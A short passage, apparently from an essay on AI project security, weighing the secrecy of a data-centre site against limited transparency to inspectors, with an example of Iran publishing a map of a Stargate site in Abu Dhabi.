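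Secrecy can also fail without the project noticing. Iran published a map of the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi to frighten the companies building it. A state planning a surprise attack would have kept the map secret, and the companies could have gone on believing nobody knew where the site was.

An AI project could let inspectors see what kind of training it is doing, which might calm a rival, while keeping its guards' schedules and the layout of its cooling system secret. If it hides the whole site, police officers who don't know that the warehouse contains an AI project will have little reason to report a stranger photographing its transformers.
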